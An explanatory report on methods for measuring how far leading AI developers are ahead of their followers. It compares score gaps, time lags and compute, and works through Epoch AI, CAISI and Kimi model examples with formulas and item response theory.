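# Methods for measuring how far the leading AI developer is ahead of its followers

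## What does it mean to say that one AI developer is ahead?

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its developer sets by training it on data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China train these models and release new ones every few months. Governments, investors and researchers want to know which developer is ahead and by how much. Analysts estimate the lead indirectly, by giving many models the same tasks and comparing the results, and their estimates differ a good deal.

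Four estimates from the spring of 2026 show how measurements of the lead vary. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, puts the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, found that the best models anyone can download had trailed the best other models by an average of four months since January. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the frontier. Independent analysts who compared results on 17 tests put downloadable models eight to ten months behind on tests with unpublished tasks and four to six months behind on public ones.

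| Who made the estimate | Leader and follower | Distance | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Best US model, best Chinese model | 2.7% | Score |
| Epoch AI | Best closed models, best open-weight models | 4 months | Time |
| CAISI | Leading US models, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Time |
| Independent analysts, result for tests with unpublished tasks | Best closed models, best open-weight models | 8–10 months | Time |

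Some of these figures do not conflict, because the rows compare different leaders and followers. Some are also in different units, and a percentage has to be converted into months, or months into a percentage, before the two can be compared. But the second and fourth rows make the same comparison in the same unit, and the fourth figure is at least double the second.

Sources also disagreed that summer about how a single model compared with its American rivals. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A day later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its claim largely on tests in which Kimi K3 beat the newest American models at front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that visitors see. A week after the release, the British and American government testing institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) jointly tested the model on a 32-step attack on a simulated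 company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. *On Kimi K3*, by the commentator Zvi, put the model at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six. These judgements can all be reasonable, because the meaning of "ahead" depends on who is being compared, at what, and in which unit.

### Models, developers and the frontier

Epoch AI's table of models contains most of the information needed to compare Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2.5 with open weights on 27 January 2026, and the model scores 148.22 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI, a US developer, released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with access only through its own service, and the model scores 150.00. The ECI is a single number per model that Epoch fits to results on many benchmarks.

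A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The gap between two models can be much larger on one benchmark than on another. In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 100% of one set of competition mathematics problems and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46%.

The frontier, on a given measure and date, is the best score that any publicly released model has reached by then. This excludes models that developers have finished but not released to the public. Anthropic's policy essay *2028* (2026) mentions one such model, Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to selected partners. Developers can also keep a finished model to themselves for months. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic and OpenAI often do this, while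 Chinese developers tend to rush their models out. The article suggests that this difference might add two months to the American lead, but that is one writer's personal estimate, and outsiders have little evidence to check it against.

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. A developer's country doesn't determine which kind of model it releases, though people often confuse the two distinctions because several of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. Epoch lists Qwen 3.6 Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as closed and gpt-oss-120b, from the American company OpenAI, as open.

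The size of a developer's lead depends on which follower it is compared with, so a reader told that "the gap" is small needs to know which follower is meant. The Arena leaderboard, for example, rates models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. In the March 2026 ratings used by Stanford HAI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points. The next company, xAI, was 8 points behind, the best Chinese model 39 and the best open-weight model 49.

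### Points, months and compute

When Kimi K2.5 was released, it had an ECI score of 148.22, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, out since December, had 154.19. The capability gap, which is the difference in score on the same date, was therefore 6 points. OpenAI had already passed 148.22 with GPT-5 in August, so the lag, which is the time between the leader and the follower reaching the same score, was nearly six months.

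The third unit is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, a figure it marks as speculative, and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, about an eleventh as much. This ratio only compares how much compute the two companies used. It clearly doesn't measure how much better GPT-5 is, because Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of it. A capability difference can be expressed in compute as a compute equivalence, which is how many times more compute the follower's model would need to reach the leader's score if nothing else about its training changed.

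Someone choosing a model to use this week needs to know the gap in points, preferably on the tasks they need it for. The gap in months is useful for judging how long only the leader has a capability. The gap in compute is useful for questions about chips, because governments can count and withhold them.

A percentage such as Stanford's 2.7% is also a score gap, calculated by dividing a 39-point rating difference by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464. Such percentages are still quoted alongside gaps measured in months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of "around 3 percent", the lowest on record.

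A gap in points does not convert to months at a fixed rate. Epoch puts the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, but Epoch's average lag for open models is four months, so the conversion evidently involves choices. The amount of progress made in a month also varies. Zvi thinks that Kimi K3 is fewer months behind than its predecessors were, but that "the months are denser now".

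### Odds and the logistic curve

Arena ratings, composite indices and measures of the length of task a model can finish all use the same underlying mathematics.

Suppose a model solves a task 8 times in 10. Its probability of success, p, is 80%, and its odds are successes divided by failures, p/(1 − p), or 4 to 1. A rise of a given number of percentage points multiplies the odds by more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. For example, a nine-point rise from 50% to 59% takes the odds from 1 to about 1.4, while one from 90% to 99% takes them from 9 to 99.

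The logistic curve turns the difference between two numbers into a probability. CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. As ability rises above difficulty, the chance climbs quickly and then levels off towards 100%. It falls towards 0% in the same way as ability drops below difficulty, so the curve is S-shaped. The odds of success are e to the power (θ − δ), where θ is ability and δ is difficulty, so adding a fixed amount to a model's ability multiplies its odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales ability so that a 200-point gain roughly triples the odds and a 400-point gain multiplies them by ten.

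CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The difference is 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 10 to the power 460/400, or about 14. For three imaginary tasks the curve then implies:

| Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 61% | 51 percentage points |
| Middling | 50% | 93% | 43 percentage points |
| Easy | 90% | 99% | 9 percentage points |

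One and the same difference in ability can look like a chasm or a rounding matter, depending on how hard the tasks are.

A 400-point lead on this scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, not ten times the probability. The Decoder, an AI news site, confused the two in a chart caption, which said that 400 points mean a tenfold jump in probability. For a model that solves a task half the time, that would be an impossible 500%, while tenfold odds raise its chance from 50% to 91%. The two measures are close only when success is rare. For example, tenfold odds raise a 1% chance to about 9%.

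The other methods replace task difficulty with a different quantity. An Arena rating uses the ability of the rival model, and p is the chance that a voter prefers the model's answer to the rival's. A time horizon uses how long the task takes a skilled human, and the horizon is the task length at which the model's chance of success has dropped to a stated level, usually 50%.

A stronger model is not stronger by quite the same factor on every task, although all this assumes it is. CAISI rates Claude Opus 4.6 at 999, about 200 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so Claude's odds of solving any given task should be about three times as high. But DeepSeek's model scored slightly higher on four of the nine benchmarks, three of them in mathematics.

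### Who uses the estimates

Lag figures come up most often in the debate over export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the US Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic's May 2026 essay describes American systems as "at least several months ahead" and says that tighter controls and an end to distillation (training a model on the outputs of another) might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the companies these measures would hold back, which may bias its forecast. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, argued that every month counts because the US is "only six to nine months ahead", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

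The lag alone does not show whether export controls on chips work. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that should give them a lead of around 13 months, but IFP thinks distillation reduces it by about six and a half. If so, the observed lag of about seven months is the net result of two large, opposing effects, and it could shrink or grow without any change in the chip supply.

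Since September 2026, the same numbers have figured in a debate about slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. The policies on offer suggested "the larger, the better". A more exact estimate of the lead will not help people who have no threshold to compare it with.

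Cyber defenders have a more definite use for a lag. Developers of closed models can watch for misuse and cut off users, but once an open-weight model is released, anyone can remove its safeguards and no one can recall the copies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), therefore treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. It measured a gap in cyber skills of 4 to 7 months for recent open-weight models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This is a backward-looking lag, meaning how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. Defenders would rather know the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the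 latest jumps at the frontier.

Estimates of the lead are also used in claims about whether one developer or several will end up with power over AI. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considers an excessive concentration of power in one person or company one of the two major risks of AI. The gap between the leading company and the next few matters more to that risk than the gap between countries. Anthropic thinks a small gap is also dangerous, because closely matched developers feel pressure to release models before testing them properly.

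Observers disagree about how many developers are at the front. Stanford HAI found four American companies within 25 Arena points of one another in March 2026. By September Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated the frontier and that the rest would struggle to catch up. He based this on revenues and a mathematical result as well as benchmark scores. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers, any of which might produce the next strong model.

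## How is a gap in scores converted into months?

On a graph of the leader's and the follower's best scores over time, the capability gap is the vertical distance between the two lines, and the lag is the horizontal distance.

An economist described the horizontal measure long before anyone applied it to AI. In *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, Sicherl (1987) defined the time distance between two groups or countries as the number of years between the dates on which they reach the same level of some indicator, such as income or life expectancy. In one of his examples, women in Finnish manufacturing earned about as much per hour in 1976, after inflation, as men had earned in 1969, so they were seven years behind. In *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures*, Sicherl (2011) recommends using time distance alongside the usual measures of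 a gap.

The main advantage of converting a gap into months is that a month is the same length on every test, while the value of a point varies. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 beat Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points on a set of science questions and by 29 on a set of mathematics problems. We can't tell from these figures whether the lead was larger in science or in mathematics. Lags are easier to compare. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects such estimates, puts open models 6–7 months behind in cyber skills and about 7 months behind at reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

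### The formulas

Developers release models one at a time, so their best score rises in steps. Let L(t) be the highest score among all the models the leader has released by date t, and let F(t) be the same for the follower. Both are running maximums, so a new model raises L or F only if it beats every earlier model on its side, and few do. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) tracked 324 open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another score that combines many benchmarks, and only 23 of them raised the highest open-model score.

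Now let T_L(s) be the first date on which the leader reached a score of at least s, and T_F(s) the first date on which the follower did. Then, on date t:

capability gap = L(t) − F(t)

backward-looking lag = t − T_L(F(t))

forward-looking lag = T_F(L(t)) − t

The backward-looking lag uses only past dates, because T_L(F(t)) is the day the leader first reached the follower's present score. The forward-looking lag depends on a future date, so it is always a forecast. Sicherl called the two lags "ex-post" and "ex-ante", and pointed out that policy can still change the ex-ante lag.

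If both developers' scores rise at a constant rate, the backward-looking lag is the gap divided by the leader's rate, and the forward-looking lag is the gap divided by the follower's. A follower that improves more slowly than the leader will therefore take longer than the backward-looking lag to reach the leader's current score.

Reading the lag directly off the release dates doesn't require straight lines. It also doesn't depend on the scale, a property that Sicherl valued. If someone replaces every score with its logarithm or the corresponding odds, the gap in points changes, but the order of the models stays the same, so the dates and the lag do too.

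### A worked case: Kimi K2.6

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.60 in Epoch AI's table. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.45. The backward-looking lag was therefore 153 days, or 5.0 months. The best closed model when Kimi K2.6 came out was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.73, so the capability gap was 6.1 points.

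Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.35. The capability gap jumped to 7.8 points, while the backward-looking lag grew by three days, only because three days had passed. A new model from the leader can't affect this lag, because the date on which the leader passed the follower's level is already fixed.

Between the follower's releases, this lag grows by one day every day. It falls only when the follower releases something better. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind on the day it came out and 8.4 months behind on 19 April, the day before K2.6 replaced it. An analyst who measures the lag only on the follower's release days, as yaroslavvb does, records only its lowest values. Epoch AI averages over every day in the period, which gives a longer lag from the same scores.

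### Which of the leader's models to count from

A follower's model almost never has exactly the same score as one of the leader's. Kimi K2.6, for example, scores between GPT-5 Pro (150.21, released by OpenAI on 7 October 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro. There are several ways to deal with this.

The formula above counts from Gemini 3 Pro, the nearest leader model above the follower, Kimi K2.6, and gives 5.0 months. This is the shortest defensible lag, because if the closed developers were improving steadily between releases, they could have built a model that matched Kimi K2.6's score of 151.60 some time before November. Counting from GPT-5 Pro, the nearest leader model below, gives 6.4 months, which is too long because GPT-5 Pro scored lower than Kimi K2.6. Interpolation draws a straight line between the two leader models and finds the date when it crosses the follower's score. Kimi K2.6 is 43% of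 the way up from GPT-5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, and 43% of the way through the six weeks between their releases is 25 October, so the interpolated lag is 5.8 months.

Unlike the direct reading, interpolation depends on the scale used for the scores. A score 43% of the way between two others would be at a different percentage if the scale were stretched unevenly.

AISI uses a looser version of model matching, in which it looks for the closed model that the open one most resembles. It judged that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks and like the older Claude Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. Its range of 4 to 7 months comes from the release dates of those two Claude models.

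An analyst can fit one trend line to the leader's frontier and another to the follower's, ignoring the individual steps. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers this method because it doesn't favour either side and shows whether the lag is growing or shrinking. But scaling01 admits that the result depends on the type of curve fitted, and that a smooth line hides a real break in the trend. If a follower has just made a leap, its trend line will still mostly reflect its earlier models.

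Threshold crossing works on a single benchmark as well as on an index. The independent analysts who compared open and closed models on 17 tests set thresholds about every 5 percentage points. For each threshold, they measured the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed the same ones on 20 January 2025, so the gap at those thresholds was 4.3 months.

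This method tends to give longer lags than the nearest model above, because a strong new model from the follower can reach several thresholds at once, including some that the leader reached long before. With a threshold at every whole point of the ECI, Kimi K2.5 would have reached two at once. GPT-5 had first reached 148 points 5.7 months earlier, and o3 had first reached 147 points 9.4 months earlier. The average lag is 7.5 months, although the nearest model above was less than 6 months old.

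Threshold crossing also requires every important model to have been tested. If a developer's best model is missing, a weaker or later model appears to cross first. The analysts judged each threshold individually and discarded those where they thought this had happened. Luck also affects the result, because the first model to cross a threshold is often one that scored a little above its true level, and the side with more tested models has more chances of getting such a score.

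### Kimi K3

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 applied several of these estimators to it. Epoch had not yet published an ECI score for the model, so scaling01 calculated a provisional score of 155.5 from the benchmark results that Epoch and Moonshot had released.

| Estimator | Counted from | Lag of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest model above | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |
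| Interpolation | Between the two models | 5.3 months |
| Nearest model below | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 5.3 months |
| Trend lines | American and Chinese frontiers | 6.1 months |

Interpolation and the nearest model below agree here because Kimi K3 scored almost the same as GPT-5.3 Codex, so a small change in either score could change the result. In the table that Epoch AI published in May, GPT-5.3 Codex has 155.9, slightly more than the estimate for Kimi K3. With that score, GPT-5.3 Codex becomes the nearest model above, GPT-5.2 Pro from December becomes the nearest below, and the range moves from 4.4–5.3 months to 5.3–7.1 months. Epoch recalculates the index as results come in, so scores from different editions are not strictly comparable, but a recalculation can easily shift a score by a few tenths of a point.

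To measure the forward-looking lag, scaling01 asked when Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That model's ECI score of 161 is also an estimate, which scaling01 converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, which scaling01 reports as a gap of 11 months.

Those 11 months are counted from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. Under the same forecast, China would need less than 8 more months from the day Kimi K3 was released. Either figure could reasonably be called a forward-looking lag, but readers can easily mistake the 11 months for the time remaining when it is compared with a backward-looking lag of 5 months.

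The forecast also conflicts with one of the lines that scaling01 fitted to individual developers. Moonshot's line reaches 161 in December 2026, more than two months before the line for China as a whole. The two dates can't both be right, because the Chinese frontier is the best score of any Chinese developer and must reach every level at least as early as Moonshot does. The lines disagree because they are fitted to different sets of models. Since that difference alone moves the date by more than two months, the forecast supports little more than an estimate of around the turn of the year, if the trends hold.

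### Levels the follower has not reached yet

Gemini 3 Pro passed both 151 and 153 points on the ECI on the same day in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was the first open model to reach 151, 5.0 months later. No open model with an ECI score had reached 153 by the end of May 2026, so the lag at that score was at least 6.3 months.

Suppose an analyst estimates how long open models take to match a new closed one by averaging only the clocks that have stopped. The average includes the 5.0 months but leaves out the other clock, which is certain to end up longer, because its final length is still unknown. The same thing happens at every level near the frontier, where the data include the quick matches but not yet the slow ones. This makes the average lag too short, especially for the leader's newest models, which are the ones people care about. On scaling01's estimate of its score, Kimi K3 eventually stopped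 the clock at 153 points after 7.9 months, unless an open model without a score had reached that level first.

Statisticians call an observation like the clock at 153 points censored, meaning that they know only its minimum value. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, includes each unfinished case in the calculation for as long as it was observed.

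If a follower matched two of four thresholds after 4 and 6 months, and still hasn't matched the other two after 5 and 8 months, averaging the two completed lags gives 5 months. The Kaplan–Meier method also uses the unmatched thresholds. At 4 months the follower matches one of the four, leaving 75% unmatched. The threshold with only 5 months of records then drops out, so two are still under observation at 6 months. The follower matches one of them, which halves the estimated unmatched share to 37.5%. The estimated median lag is 6 months, because that is when the share first drops below half. With real benchmarks, the method only partly corrects for unmatched thresholds, because it assumes that the lags are independent, and a follower can't pass a high threshold without passing the lower ones.

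The analysis of the 17 tests avoids the problem by dating each lag to the follower's release. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 count as the lag in January 2025, when R1 closed the gap, rather than in September 2024, when o1-preview came out. Every lag dated this way has already ended, so its length is known. However, this measure is backward-looking and can't show how long the newest closed models will stay ahead.

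### Why 8 points became four months

Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points and average lag of four months cover the same models and the same period, from 1 January to 28 May 2026, but they seem inconsistent at first. Epoch AI has also measured the frontier rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rate is about 15 in another analysis. At those rates, an 8-point gap converts to 6.9 or 6.4 months, rather than four.

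The explanation is Epoch AI's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch refits the index many times to random resamples of the benchmark results, which gives each model a spread of possible scores. If the open model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these refits, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up. The open model can therefore score lower than the closed one and still count as level with it. Epoch notes that the lag would be six months if the open model had to score higher.

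The calculation below uses the scores in Epoch's table to show how much difference this makes. It finds the average lag first with the scores unchanged, and then with 2.5 points added to each open model's score as a crude imitation of Epoch's generosity.

| Dates in 2026 | Best open model | First closed model above it | Average lag | Same, with 2.5 points added | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
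| 1–26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 | o3 | 9.0 months | GPT-5 | 5.2 months |
| 27 January–19 April | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 | 7.0 months | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.6 months |
| 20 April–28 May | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.7 months | GPT-5.2 Pro | 4.9 months |
| Whole period | | | 7.0 months | | 4.3 months |

(Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored above Kimi K2.5 for the last two weeks of the second period, but including it doesn't change any of the lags.)

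With no allowance for uncertainty in the scores, the average lag is 7.0 months, about the same as the result of the division. This is a month more than Epoch's own figure for the stricter rule, and the reason isn't clear from the table. Any allowance between 2 and 3.5 points reduces the lag to about four months. The 8-point gap and the four-month lag are both correct, because the gap compares the best estimates of the two scores, while the lag counts the open model as having caught up once its score is within the allowance.

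Epoch's rule has some merit, since a one-point difference may be only noise. But it counts two models as equal whenever no difference is detected, so noisier scores shorten the estimated lag. The four months are therefore better read as a low estimate than as the middle of the range.

Comparisons with older figures need the same caution. In 2024 TIME reported on an Epoch AI study that put the best open models about one year behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months later, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also found a delay of more than a year between the two on a set of coding tasks. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months, with a gap of about 7 points.

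Much of the apparent nine-month drop in open models' lag must come from the method, because the October average covers the whole period since January 2023, including the months when Epoch had found a lag of a year. In another Epoch AI estimate, which covers almost the same years, Chinese models are an average of seven months behind American ones, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

### When progress speeds up

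If a follower stays six months behind, the gap in points equals the progress the leader made in the last six months. When the leader speeds up, the gap grows even though the lag stays the same. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. For a follower with a constant lag, the gap would have nearly doubled.

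This is the arithmetic behind Zvi's remark that the months are denser now. It also works in reverse, as the wages in Sicherl's Finnish example show:

| Year | Men's lead in hourly pay (marks, 1970 prices) | Women's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1.58 | 11 years |
| 1976 | 2.00 | 7 years |
| 1981 | 1.75 | 11 years |

Wages grew quickly until 1976. The difference in pay widened, but women took less time than before to reach each level that men had reached. Then wages almost stopped growing, and the difference narrowed while the lag went back up to 11 years. In both periods, one column shows women catching up and the other shows them falling further behind.

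A shrinking lag in AI is therefore weak evidence that followers are closing in, unless the gap in points is shrinking as well.

### Announcement, release or internal use

All the lags so far count from a model's release, but developers often announce models earlier and use them internally earlier still. Epoch AI's table shows that OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, was therefore 7.5 months behind o3's release and 11.4 months behind its announcement. The longer figure assumes that the model OpenAI announced was already as good as the one it released four months later, which outsiders can't check.

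According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the April launch. Measuring from that date would lengthen the forward-looking lag from 11 months to more than 12. scaling01 kept the April date because nobody knows whether the February version was the same model, or when other developers' models were first used internally.

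Internal dates would also have to apply to both sides. If the leader holds a finished model back for h_L months and the follower for h_F months, then

lag between finished models = lag between releases + h_L − h_F

Delays before release affect the lag only if one side waits longer than the other. scaling01 thinks that American developers test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese ones, and that this could add about a month to the American lead. ChinaTalk guessed two months on similar grounds. Neither adjustment is relevant to a company choosing a model, because it can't use a model before its release. The adjustments matter more to a government that wants to know which country could build something first.

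## How do composite indices put models on one scale?

Measuring a lag requires scores for the leader and the follower on the same scale, often for models released years apart. A single benchmark rarely covers such a wide range of ability. WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, can't separate OpenAI's o1 from its stronger successor o3, because both would get almost everything right. Early language models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Most models also have scores on only some of the benchmarks in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compiles 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

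A composite index turns results on many benchmarks into one score per model. Some indices are weighted averages. Others, including CAISI's and the ECI, estimate an underlying ability that would explain the pattern of results.

### Weighted averages

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. If s₁, s₂ and so on are a model's scores on the benchmarks, and w₁, w₂ and so on are weights that add up to 1, then

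index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

This calculation is easy to follow, but someone has to choose the weights. According to scaling01, 58% of the weight goes to short coding problems and to agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. scaling01 treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability, and also objects that the average ignores how difficult each benchmark is.

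An average is also only fair if every model has taken every test. Suppose three imaginary models have these results:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Average of tests taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not taken | 50% |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| New | Not taken | 50% | 50% |

The averages are identical, although the middle model clearly beats the old one and the new model clearly beats the middle one.

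### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Exam designers have the same problem when students sit different papers, and item response theory is their solution. CAISI applies it to AI by treating models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. CAISI's formula p = σ(θ − δ), with ability θ and difficulty δ, is the simplest version, known as the one-parameter model. Solving it for the logarithm of the odds gives

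ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ − δ

If models A and B attempt the same task, subtracting one equation from the other removes the difficulty:

ln(odds of A) − ln(odds of B) = θ_A − θ_B

Any task that two models both attempt is evidence about the difference in their abilities, even if nobody knows how hard the task is. Assume that all tasks within each imaginary test are equally hard. On the easy test, the middle model's odds of solving a task are 9 to 1 and the old model's are 1 to 1, so the middle model's odds are nine times as high. On the hard test, the new model's odds are nine times the middle model's. The new model therefore has 81 times the old model's odds on any task, although the two never took the same test. On CAISI's scale, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten, the new and old models are 763 points apart.

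No set of abilities and difficulties reproduces real results exactly. The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. That probability is the product of one factor per attempt, which is p if the model solved the task and 1 − p if it failed. A computer adjusts the abilities and difficulties to maximize this product. A task that a model never attempted adds no factor, so missing results don't count as failures.

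Let x_j be 1 if a model solved task j and 0 if it failed, and let w_j be the task's weight. The best estimate of that model's ability is then the one for which

Σ w_j p_j = Σ w_j x_j

An item response model gives each AI model the ability at which the weighted number of tasks it is expected to solve equals the weighted number it did solve. So if two AI models have attempted the same tasks, the one with the higher weighted average always gets the higher ability. An item response model can handle missing results, and it spaces the AI models differently than an average does, but someone still has to choose the weights.

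The method can also fill in missing scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted only some of the hacking puzzles in one of CAISI's benchmarks, and CAISI used those results to estimate that the model would solve 32% of the full set.

### CAISI's estimate of eight months

For its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI fitted the one-parameter model to results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It weighted five domains equally (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. The fit produced the scores of 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1,260 for GPT-5.5.

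To convert scores into months, CAISI fitted a straight trend line to the scores of each country's frontier models, using least squares. The American line reaches each level about eight months before the Chinese one. Model matching gives a similar estimate, because DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

tomwong001, in *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, read approximate values off CAISI's chart and judged that the two lines rise at roughly the same rate. If so, CAISI's data show a fairly steady lag, and neither a Chinese catch-up nor a growing American lead.

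CAISI published scores on nine benchmarks for the models in its comparison, which lets us check how much the weights matter. Three of the nine benchmarks test mathematics and one, ARC-AGI-2, tests abstract reasoning. If each domain has equal weight, ARC-AGI-2 counts as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined. The table below shows the published scores averaged in several ways.

| Benchmarks and weights | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
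|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, equal weight per domain | 63% | 71% | 83% |
| All nine, equal weight per benchmark | 72% | 77% | 87% |
| Without PortBench, equal weight per domain | 66% | 73% | 83% |
| Without PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, equal weight per domain | 84% | 85% | 89% |

These are plain averages rather than fitted abilities, and CAISI's fit also used older benchmarks, but the averages show which benchmarks produce the gap. With equal domain weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro is 20 points behind GPT-5.5, and almost 18 of those points come from three benchmarks: ARC-AGI-2, the hacking puzzles of CTF-Archive-Diamond, and PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language. Without those three, DeepSeek V4 Pro is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about two months old. It ranks in about the same place on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

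Critics have focused on the undisclosed tasks. In a Hacker News thread titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter thought the most likely explanation was that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests, but also offered a less charitable one, that American models do best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". The commenter pointed out that testers can bias the result if they miss more faults in some models' runs than in others, and said they would not be surprised if a Chinese-led evaluation reached the opposite conclusion.

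CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite beforehand and didn't choose benchmarks based on results, which is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking. The complaint about secrecy applies fully only to PortBench, because the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, controls the ARC-AGI-2 tasks and CTF-Archive-Diamond is public. Leaving out PortBench reduces DeepSeek's deficit only from 20 points to 17.

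The weights are harder to defend, because choosing the benchmarks in advance doesn't show that hacking and abstract puzzles should each count for a fifth of general ability. The hacking benchmark, on which DeepSeek's score is partly an estimate, also contributes the most to the gap, nearly 8 of the 20 points. Eight months is a fair result for CAISI's mix of skills, but the lag is probably much shorter in mathematics or science.

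### A changed suite in July

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber capabilities alone, CAISI placed it level with Claude Opus 4.6, released just over four months before GLM-5.2.

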